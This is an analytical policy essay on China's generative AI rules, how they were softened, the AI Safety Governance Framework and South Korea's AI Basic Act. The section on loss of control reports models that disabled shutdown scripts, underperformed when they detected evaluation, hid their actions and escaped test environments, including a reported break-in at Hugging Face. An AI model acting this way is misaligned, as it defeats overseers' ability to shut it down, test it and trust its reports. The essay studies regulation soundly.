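Dropping the fines was a small concession. The draft capped them at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and penalties under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws still apply. Officials can also still suspend a service, which would cost the operator of a popular chatbot far more. However, the draft's penalty clause had also let them shut a service down permanently, while the harshest penalty in the final clause is suspension.

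Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, welcomed the exemption for research and internal tools. They wrote in *平衡与发展* that it greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use AI in their own offices. The draft had covered companies that "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public, which could mean that the rules applied from the first day of training or only from launch. The final text settled the question in the industry's favour. Some companies that sell only to businesses are still covered, because Article 22 counts a company that supplies a model through an API as a provider. The clearest beneficiary is a laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house, because these rules do not apply to it.

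The draft already provided for state support for domestic algorithms and frameworks. The final text extended this to chips, shared computing power, public platforms for training data and the opening of government data. It also committed regulators to an "inclusive and prudent" approach, a stock phrase for regulating new industries lightly. Most of these clauses only "encourage" or "promote" these goals and give no ministry a budget or a deadline, so a company could hardly enforce them.

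Users also lost some protections that attracted less notice. The draft prohibited companies from profiling users based on what they typed, but the final text does not. The draft required providers to keep all users from depending too heavily on a chatbot or becoming addicted to it, while the final duty covers only minors. The final text did expand the draft's requirement that companies handle users' requests to correct, delete or block their personal data, adding requests to see, copy or supplement it.

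### Seven signatures

The CAC released the April draft alone, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The order issuing the final text (2023) lists the CAC's director first, followed by the heads of the NDRC, the education ministry, the science ministry, MIIT, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator. According to the order, a CAC meeting adopted the measures on 23 May and the other six bodies agreed to them.

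As the placement expectation implies, the body responsible for safety needed the agreement of bodies responsible for growth, and the text became friendlier to industry. Needing their agreement is stronger evidence for the expectation than consultation alone would be.

Joint signatures were not new, though. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists MIIT and the police in its notes among the issuers of both the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the deep synthesis rules. The new signatories in 2023 included the science ministry and the NDRC, the planning agency. Carnegie considers it particularly important that the NDRC signed second, because the order of signatures in China partly reflects influence and affects budgets and careers. In the same period, the NDRC was trying to make it routine to assess how new regulations would affect the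 economy and business sentiment. If that assessment became binding, the NDRC would have a standing check on safety rules, which would support the case for placement much more strongly than one signature does.

In a rival account, law professor Angela Zhang writes that the final text "appears to be" a compromise after intense negotiations between the CAC and other authorities, and that the advocates of AI development had gained the upper hand. Article 16 does read like a compromise. It assigns supervision of generative AI to eight kinds of authority, from the internet regulator to the press regulator, "according to their respective duties". The article on penalties also no longer singles out the CAC.

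The bargaining and pilot-agency accounts overlap, since a ministry whose agreement is necessary has something to bargain with, but they imply different enforcement. If a growth ministry had taken charge, enforcement would probably have been as lenient as the wording. Instead, the CAC turned the short Article 17 into a demanding pre-launch test and kept control of it. The growth ministries got much of the wording they wanted, but the CAC still decides who may launch, which fits the bargaining account better.

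Still, neither account has direct evidence from inside the negotiations. Carnegie also describes pressure from outside government: scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and Baidu, which had a chatbot in limited release, lobbied quietly. The CAC might have softened its own draft in response, before any ministry objected. The order gives the date the CAC adopted the measures, but not which clauses had changed by then.

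### Zhang's argument that the rules are a signal

Zhang argues that the Interim Measures do little to protect the Chinese public and serve mainly to signal to investors and officials that Beijing supports the industry. The argument builds on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that laws influence people by showing what the authorities want and giving people a common point around which to coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment.

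Zhang thinks both effects are unusually strong in China. Officials and judges answer to superiors, so they look for signs of what the leadership wants in new rules, especially where the wording is vague. A finished law is also a more credible signal than a speech, because ministries with opposing aims had to agree on it. Deletions from a draft can be as informative as additions. The first draft of China's e-commerce law had eight detailed articles on data protection, and drafters removed most of them after technology companies lobbied. On Zhang's reading, investors could take the lenient final law as encouragement.

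Zhang offers three kinds of evidence on generative AI. First, the measures largely restate existing law. For example, they forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when they train a model but do not define infringement, which is what companies and authors are fighting over. Second, most of the edits after April favoured providers. Third, the government had reason to reassure the industry. The campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June 2023. Zhang also argues that the Chinese state has little reason to be hard on AI companies because, besides making AI policy, it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products.

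The direction of the edits is clear, but their purpose is harder to establish. Even a regulator indifferent to investors would have had to drop a rule that no language model could obey, so some of what Zhang treats as a signal may be the correction of a bad draft. The reaction of investors would be a better test. Carnegie reports that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025. A weak economy and American limits on investment in China could account for the fall, so it does not refute Zhang, but any reassurance was not enough to prevent it. Zhang also concedes that rules labelled "interim" are a weak commitment.

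Others regard the rules as a serious burden. Zhang cites industry experts who warn that duties on content, data, intellectual property and ethics could hold back Chinese innovation, and lawyers who found the new security assessment notably stricter than earlier ones for online services. Carnegie judges that the technical standures that followed the measures made companies' duties clearer but were "still highly burdensome". Zhang describes China as the only country at the time to require something like a licence before such a service could launch, but she adds that only services able to influence public opinion need one, which spares many small companies. In practice, that category includes almost every public chatbot, so the exemption covers fewer services than the wording suggests.

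Zhang's thesis holds in a more limited form. She calls China's approach "bifurcated", meaning that it controls information strictly but treats industry favorably, and most of the burdens that companies complain about come from the information controls. The Interim Measures do little for a user who gets false information about a medicine from a chatbot, while a wrong answer about Taiwan can keep the chatbot's maker off the market.

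### Does controlling speech explain the rules?

The clauses on political content survived the softening of the draft, and some were expanded, as would be expected if the measures exist to protect the regime. The draft prohibited subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, false information and anything that might disrupt the economic or social order. The final text narrowed "false information" to false and harmful information and dropped the catch-all about disruption, but it added bans on harming national security and interests, damaging the national image and undermining social stability. A new Article 20 also requires the CAC to have other organisations take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

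Developmental-state theory does not explain why the list of political offences grew longer when the text was otherwise becoming easier for companies to comply with. Part of the change may have been made for consistency with the deep synthesis rules, which already mentioned the national image, but it still contrasts clearly with the accuracy clause.

The CAC's history supports the same conclusion. Zhang traces more than 30 Chinese regulations on online content and says the government acted early on AI mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. In April 2018 the authorities had app stores temporarily remove Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, over inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its recommendation algorithm, which had promoted whatever users liked. The authorities required the company to combine the algorithm with human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist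 values, and the rules on generative AI take much the same approach.

Yet the CAC dropped the three-month deadline for companies to train forbidden content out of their models rather than just filter it. A government that wanted only to censor would have kept that deadline. Carnegie suggests an explanation that fits the regime-protection account: a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen does far less damage than a post that millions share. This is plausible, but it lets fear of dissent explain both strict rules and loose ones, which makes the account nearly impossible to test.

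The article-by-article record supports different explanations for different provisions. Regime protection explains what the CAC refused to give up. It poorly explains the clauses on chips and computing power and the removal of the ban on profiling users, for which the growth ministries and the companies are more likely responsible.

### Strictness and confidence

Carnegie places the measures in a longer cycle in which China's leaders favour growth and loosen the rules when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. It divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

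From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders believed the country was catching up with the United States and regulated AI very little. The science ministry led, and the CAC was marginal. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

Between 2020 and late 2022, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many in the party thought China had largely caught up. The CAC became the dominant regulator and wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Some of these rules, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce, but officials learned from them what information to ask companies for.

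ChatGPT ended that confidence. It appeared within days of the deep synthesis rules, soon after new American controls on chip exports and during protests against pandemic lockdowns. Economic growth for 2022 fell to 3.1 percent. In this third period, which lasted until early 2025, the CAC started with its usual strict draft and ended with the Interim Measures. The fourth period began when DeepSeek's R1 restored the leadership's confidence, although the economy remained weak.

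The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only three completed periods, and technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together in all of them. Either could have driven the policy, as could politics, since the strict years included the party's centenary and a campaign against inequality. Confidence and growth have diverged only in the fourth period, making it the first real test of their separate effects. Carnegie found early signs that control was returning. The authorities in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's staff reportedly surrendered their passports. But those steps protect a national asset and do nothing to make its products safer, and Carnegie left open which way policy would go.

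Under both the timing expectation and Carnegie's cycle, a state will be lenient while its industry is behind. They differ on what ends the leniency, which is visible harm in the timing expectation and confidence in Carnegie's account. The strict rules of 2022 support Carnegie's account, since they followed success in facial recognition and anxiety about algorithms' influence on opinion.

Neither idea easily explains what China did in 2023. It was behind in AI and alarmed about it, and no AI accident at home had pushed it to act, yet it imposed binding rules and tested chatbots before launch. The argument that a capable state can regulate early would predict this. Fear of what chatbots might say would also lead to early regulation, and it better explains why the tests concentrate on speech.

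### Labels, companions and courts

Since then, China has added rules one kind of product at a time. Its labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible notices on AI-generated content and hidden tags in the file's metadata. The Interim Measures already required labels on images and video, but officials have plenty of room to be lenient when a company breaches that duty. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), regulators that autumn were combining new rules with enforcement and guidance to industry on AI, connected vehicles, online platforms and the protection of minors.

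China next regulated companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), interim measures on "anthropomorphized interactive" AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Three years earlier, the CAC had narrowed the duty to prevent users from depending on chatbots so that it covered only minors. The separate rules suggest that the government came to regard human-like chatbots as a problem in their own right. Prosecutors could also take the harsher step of bringing criminal charges, as they did against the founder of Alien Chat.

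The courts have been more cautious. In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that judges had respected the "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*). On 7 September the court issued its first set of rules for AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Its 24 articles of guidance for judges rely on existing statutes because China has no general AI law.

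Under Article 3, an injured person has to show that the company or user was at fault, unless a statute imposes stricter liability. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, how serious the risks were, and what precautions were technically possible. According to the *People's Daily* (2026), the reason for requiring fault is that heavy liability at an early stage of the industry could discourage innovation.

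Article 7 applies the rule to false or harmful output. The teacher whom Lakeside's chatbot called a criminal has to notify Lakeside, giving preliminary evidence and a real name. If Lakeside promptly stops the false answers, it usually isn't liable under this article, but if it does nothing, it has to pay for the harm. If a user deliberately prompted the chatbot to give the false answers, the user is liable, and Lakeside may be too if it ignores the notice. Chinese law already treated internet platforms this way.

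The guidance did not give companies everything they wanted. According to *技术不是“免责牌”* in the court's newspaper, *People's Court Daily* (2026), judges who reviewed the guidance during drafting insisted that companies cannot profit without taking responsibility. They also said that courts might hold a provider liable without any notice if the violation was obvious. The article cites two earlier cases about false AI output. The provider won the first but lost the other, in which the AI had invented a criminal charge. An official of the court told *China Youth Daily* (2026) that victims of sexual deepfakes can also ask a court to order an AI provider to act before the harm spreads.

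These provisions complicate the instruments expectation, which would be weakened if damages suits by injured users changed what companies build. China now has clearer rules for such suits. But a company that is liable mainly for ignoring complaints has more reason to hire people to answer them than to build a more truthful model. The provisions on copyright may have more effect on engineering. A developer that denies copying must produce evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model, so it has a reason to keep good records.

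The court avoided the hardest question for the industry, whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Judge Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said opinions differed widely. Zhang had found the same gap in the Interim Measures. According to Chambers, Chinese copyright law has no exception for text and data mining, so the practice remains legally risky. The guidance is more generous on personal data. Companies may generally train on information that people have lawfully made public, within reasonable limits, unless those people have refused or the use would seriously affect them.

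The new rules arrived in small steps, each for a particular product or kind of dispute, rather than as the abrupt tightening that the timing expectation implies. The most authoritative of them calls on judges to be lenient with the industry. The stated reason for leniency, that the industry is immature, is also becoming less convincing. *People's Court Daily* puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, eight times the State Council's earlier goal for 2020. An industry of that size, with models near the global frontier, is hard to call immature. If leniency continues after catch-up, competition with the United States may explain it better than immaturity does.

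The court was responding to a build-up of ordinary disputes over cloned voices, swapped faces and invented facts. Its response therefore doesn't test the second half of the expectation, which concerns what a government does after a grave public harm. Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once a danger is clear, because failing to do so would damage the party's legitimacy. She worries that the full harm from AI may become clear only when it is too late to reverse.

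## China's plans for AI that could escape human control

Tests under China's filing rules cover what a chatbot says. A separate, voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, sets out the government's plans for AI that deceives its makers, breaks into other systems or refuses to shut down. TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024. Over that time, TC260 has gone from treating loss of control as a distant ethical worry to describing it as a fault that some models already show.

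### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covered loss of control in one sentence at the end of its list of risks. It classed the risk as an ethical one and warned that AI might in future gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The framework also asked developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets.

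The 2025 version was more concrete. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two changes: a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence before it seeks power, and a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the drafters wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also discussed the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but proposed only more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

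TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now lists unexpected behaviour as a defect of models themselves, alongside false answers and weak safeguards, and cites real incidents from industry reports. It describes models that kept working after an order to shut down by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The Straits Times mentions a July 2026 break-in in which escaped OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

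According to the document, such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. A model that recognises a test can pass it and act differently afterwards. The preface also raises the question of whether AI that improves itself will develop faster than people can foresee or control.

These plans have not displaced growth as a goal. Much like version 1.0, version 3.0 makes AI innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of safety risks the "starting point" and goal, without specifying which prevails when the two conflict. The principles offer companies regulatory sandboxes, where they can make and correct mistakes while trying new products under supervision. They also promise prompt action against threats to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and human survival, the last of which was not on the equivalent list in 2024. TC260 now also wants research into agreed rules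 for catastrophic risks, which suggests that it does not yet have any.

The 2024 and 2026 lists of safety risks both include foreign export controls, because these can cut off supplies of chips and software. This entry belongs more to industrial policy than to safety, and officials who accept it can describe building a domestic chip industry as safety work.

### Grading risks and managing agents

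TC260 wants precautions to match the level of risk, which it grades by what the AI is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from Europe's standards expert in China, lists the five levels introduced in 2025: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

Suppose Lakeside, the invented start-up, uses the same model for two products. A recipe chatbot with a few thousand users would presumably get a low grade, while a system that can change prescriptions in hundreds of hospitals would get a much higher one. This approach makes sense for ordinary accidents but works badly for a model that is dangerous before it has any users, because its intelligence is the only factor that could raise its grade at that stage. The formal standard that TC260 began preparing after version 2.0 is also, according to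 SESEC, a method for grading AI applications, so a very capable model that never leaves its developer's data centre might get no grade.

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, have an appendix to themselves in version 3.0. TC260 sorts their dangers into four groups:

- *Identity and permissions*: someone steals the agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it needs.
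- *Reasoning and planning*: the agent misreads its instructions or pursues a goal that an attacker has planted.
- *Tools*: an attacker tampers with the software the agent calls on, or with the answers it gets back.
- *Memory*: the agent stores false information or leaks private information.

The document adds that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack other computers to finish it. This scenario is much closer to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control than anything in the filing standard.

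### Who wrote it, and what force it has

The CAC guided the work on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought together the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to version 2.0.

TC260 issued the framework as guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Version 3.0 has "red lines" for people who download and use open models, as a television interviewer noted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but the framework cannot impose penalties for crossing them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, the law scholar in that interview, describes the framework as a benchmark that regulators may still use when they oversee companies. Regulators already use the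 filing standard this way, although it is also only a recommendation.

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from America's standards institute, but expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI content took effect within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write the grading standard. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

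Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needed routine expert testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Spot checks are of little use without good tests, especially if a model can detect when it is being watched.

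### What developers must do before release

Very little of this is compulsory. The main instruments differ in legal force and in what they ask about dangerous capabilities:

| Instrument | Force | What it asks about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI filing | Required before public launch | Tests of content, none of weapons knowledge or escape |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding | A clause on AI that adds no new duties |
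| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
| Emergency-response guidelines | Guidance from a standards body | A brief mention of frontier risks |
| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Deception, refusal to shut down, autonomous hacking, catastrophic risk |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the revised law and the emergency guidelines, and The Straits Times describes the rules on agents. The newspaper reports that the CAC and other bodies "require" developers to improve their control over agents, but it doesn't mention any test that an agent must pass before release.

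If Lakeside turned its chatbot into an agent that could write and run code, the agent would still have to pass the content tests, but no rule would require Lakeside to check whether it would disable its own off switch. The generative AI rules would not apply to a far more capable version that Lakeside kept for its own engineers.

Scott Singer draws a similar contrast in *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. California makes companies plan for AI that could exceed human control or kill large numbers of people. China examines AI more strictly before launch than California does, but its rules concentrate on information and data.

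### The planning agency and the AI law

A national AI law could fill the gap. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman, said China would speed up work on one. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) lists this promise last, after plans for research, industrial test sites and new AI companies. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's high-technology department, said the government would press on with a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government also plans safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. These could apply to training, which the generative AI rules do not cover.

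In March 2026 the justice minister promised only faster research into legislation, and in August a foreign ministry official said much the same at the United Nations. Neither gave a date for the law or named a duty it would place on developers. Observers once expected the law in 2024, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, so a delay would not be the first.

Scholars have meanwhile drafted their own proposals. A group at Nanjing University proposed a short law that sets out principles and leaves the details to later regulations, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Wang's word "foundational" would fit such a law. If the government chooses this approach, the later regulations will settle more than the law itself, so it will matter most which body writes them.

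The NDRC's prominence gives some support to the placement expectation, which is that a body responsible for growth will also oversee safety or be able to veto safety measures. Wang was speaking at a briefing on new sources of growth. In Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026), Wang cites the year's AI safety incidents as a reason for countries to develop standards together and share warnings, then makes safety a selling point for Chinese AI by adding that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of the incidents. This was probably the break-in at Hugging Face, after which the company used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai to analyse the attack.

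But the NDRC may not be drafting the law it announced. The justice and foreign ministries have also spoken about it, and the CAC still guides the safety framework. The NDRC's statements show that the government presents the law as part of its growth policy, but not that the NDRC could block a safety rule it disliked.

### MIIT builds its own test

MIIT has started work on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies in July to help build it, partly to support compliance in the industry. The benchmark is meant to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will use automated attacks and human testers to look for false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which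 are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

MIIT's benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard has the same numbers, so both probably use the same list. That list has no entry for loss of control. The companies whose models will be tested are also helping to write the tests. Their knowledge is useful, but they have little reason to propose a test that their own models would fail.

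The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another body under MIIT, has gone further. It is a think tank with a central part in AI standards and testing. In November 2025 it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, and found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It later extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. CAICT still sees safety as a way to support industry. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that the industry can grow well only with a safety "core" inside the "flywheel" of development.

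The ministry can also draw on many other standards. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) quotes a vice minister on that total and on trials of AI ethics reviews in several cities. TC260 and two MIIT bodies are all designing safety tests, which looks more like the competition between ministries that Zeng describes than like one pilot agency in charge.

### What Xi Jinping means by control

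In late January 2026 Xi told a study session of party leaders that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, and that China must not let new technology "spiral out of control". According to The Star, he wanted officials to anticipate problems and act early.

Chinese leaders use the word "control" for many things. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion run by a Stanford University project, one expert reads the January remarks as being about future technologies in general and pays more attention to Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But it is unclear whether he shares AI safety researchers' worry that a system may pursue goals its makers never intended.

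Developmental-state theory implies that leaders will neglect a remote danger unless they see it as a threat to their own rule. Some Chinese leaders seem to be starting to see AI that way. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, and the day before version 3.0 came out, the minister of state security warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Beijing had raised the subject of AI safety without deciding what to do about it.

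### Company promises and outside tests

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits the country's AI experts with creating it and predicts substantial challenges at home and tension abroad. The association can represent China in discussions of frontier risk, but it lacks the CAC's power to withhold a filing number.

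Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. CAICT, which plays a central part in organising them, answers to the ministry that promotes the companies' industry.

Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model's ability to find security flaws in software is also useful to attackers, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Z.ai's own count, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The delay mattered because a developer cannot recall or repair every copy of a model once the weights are public, a point TC260 also makes in version 3.0.

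No rule on dangerous capabilities required Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, to wait. When it sold shares in Hong Kong in January, it warned investors about rules that included a duty to stop the spread of illegal information. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese labs tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators focus on content. If this is right, most companies will do little about loss of control until a regulator asks them to.

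The behaviour TC260 describes has now appeared in a leading Chinese model, which gives some reason for concern. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. American models have also escaped from tests, so this doesn't prove that Chinese models are worse.

Concordia AI tracks such risks on a public monitoring platform. Its *AI Safety in China* posts report that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Growing abilities may explain much of the rise, since misuse safeguards had been improving. If so, precautions were improving more slowly than the models' abilities.

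China can run such tests itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports tests of frontier models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory for five dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. Sheehan and Singer think China's evaluations of frontier risk lag behind America's, but the CAC could ask for a basic version of these tests today, so a lack of expertise only partly explains why the filing leaves them out.

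### Will the advice become binding?

There are good precedents for this view. The CAC built its pre-launch examination without a new law and could add questions about weapons, deception and shutdown the same way. TC260's first framework led to labelling standards within a year. A grading standard is in preparation, a national law is on the way, and Xi has said publicly that AI should "always remain under human control".

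However, when TC260 revised the filing standard in 2025, it dropped the passage on AI that deceives people or copies itself. The labelling rules did become binding, but they help the state control information, which it wanted to do anyway. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University, told the New York Times that China does not want "hard law" to weaken companies' incentives to innovate.

The evidence so far better supports the view that these measures will remain voluntary. Concern has grown with each version of the framework, but the duties have barely changed. Hacking is the most likely exception because it already threatens state infrastructure, as a minister has said.

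A serious accident could also change policy quickly. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed in assisted-driving mode, killing three students. The Star reports that regulators then slowed approvals for self-driving systems that carmakers were already preparing to mass-produce. This fits the timing expectation and shows that officials will delay a favoured product after people have died. But waiting for an accident is a poor way to manage a danger whose first accident might be irreversible.

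The next filing standard will be the best evidence of whether the framework is becoming binding. A pass mark for dangerous capabilities would show that the framework had become more than advice, particularly if it applied before a company used a model internally. A decision to hold back a leading company's model because of its capabilities would also show this, although outsiders might never hear of it. If the AI law contains only principles and the next standard omits these risks again, it will be hard to argue that binding rules are simply taking time.

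The theory is partly right about selectivity. As it predicts, officials require tests for political content and only recommend precautions against loss of control. But contrary to the theory, they have not ignored that risk. Version 3.0 is weak evidence of foresight, since models had already escaped from tests by then. The single sentence in version 1.0 is stronger evidence, because TC260 wrote it in 2024, when the danger was still hypothetical and no public harm had forced the government to address it.

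A committee under the CAC, not a growth ministry, wrote the framework that makes innovation the first priority. If the safety regulator has already accepted that growth comes first, the NDRC has little need for a veto, wherever safety oversight is placed. The AI law would test this if it gave the CAC power to stop a dangerous model and the CAC then used that power against a company that the NDRC and MIIT wanted to succeed.

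## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, promises support to AI companies, imposes duties on them, and puts one ministry in charge of both. South Korea is as open as China about wanting to catch up in AI, but it has competitive elections and no similar need to control what chatbots say about politics. Comparing the two countries therefore helps separate the effects of industrial policy from those of censorship.

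### A developmental state with elections

Scholars built developmental state theory partly on South Korea, whose authoritarian governments began offering the conditional credit that Amsden described in the 1960s. In 1987 mass protests won direct presidential elections. Because Korea is now a democracy, it can be expected to rely more on statutes and less on informal guidance than China or Japan.

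According to the OECD, members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced the first bill leading to the AI Basic Act in July 2020. The Assembly eventually merged 19 bills with support from both main parties and passed the result on 26 December 2024.

Democratic South Korea still aims to catch up with leading countries. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that slowing down is different for a country that is still catching up than for one that leads. He argued that Korea was in no position to slow AI, though it did need brakes that worked. His remarks, in 박's *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (2026), are an unusually plain statement of developmental-state reasoning for a minister.

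### What the Act requires

The Act and its enforcement decree have four main parts:

| Part | Who has the duty | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Support for industry | The government | A promotion plan every three years; help with research, data, computing, training, start-ups and expansion abroad |
| Transparency | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance; label generated output |
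| High-impact AI | Providers of AI that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields | Risk plan, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records kept for five years |
| Very large models | Providers of models that pass a computing threshold and meet two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; report the results to the minister |

Lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the Act's text deals with support for industry, according to Lee's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a Stimson Center paper. Under an amendment in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies must also consider AI products first when making purchases, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

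One clause ties this support to safety. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that companies may assess in advance how a high-impact product affects fundamental rights, and that government agencies must give priority consideration to products whose makers have done so. The state uses its purchases to reward a precaution, much as it once used credit to reward exports, and this is the closest the Act comes to the bargain Amsden described.

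The transparency rules affect the most companies. If Lakeside, the invented start-up from Hangzhou, opened its chatbot to Korean users, the Act would apply even though the company has no office in South Korea. Lakeside would not need a filing number or any other permission to launch, but it would have to tell users beforehand that they were dealing with generative AI and label the output. A hidden, machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary content, but a deepfake needs a label that people will notice. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, adds that an on-screen notice may be enough for content that stays inside the service, while downloadable content should carry clearer marking.

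The Act's labeling rule does little for people depicted in sexual deepfakes. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Lee points out that the Act would only have required a watermark on the results. Victims have to rely on criminal law, which punishes the people who make such images. In 2024, Telegram users were found to have made sexual deepfakes, mostly of underage girls, and that year Korea also made it a crime to view such images. This fits the timing expectation that rules tighten sharply after visible harm, but lawmakers targeted people who misuse AI rather than the companies that build it.

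*High-impact AI* covers fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, drinking water, hiring and lending. A provider has to work out whether its product qualifies, and can ask the ministry if unsure. The provider must publish the main points of its safety plans but may leave out trade secrets.

The category may be very small. On the eve of the Act, the ministry told reporters that it covered fully automated systems in critical sectors and that no service in Korea yet qualified (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Fully driverless cars might qualify later. Shin & Kim, by contrast, give recruitment and loan screening as ordinary examples.

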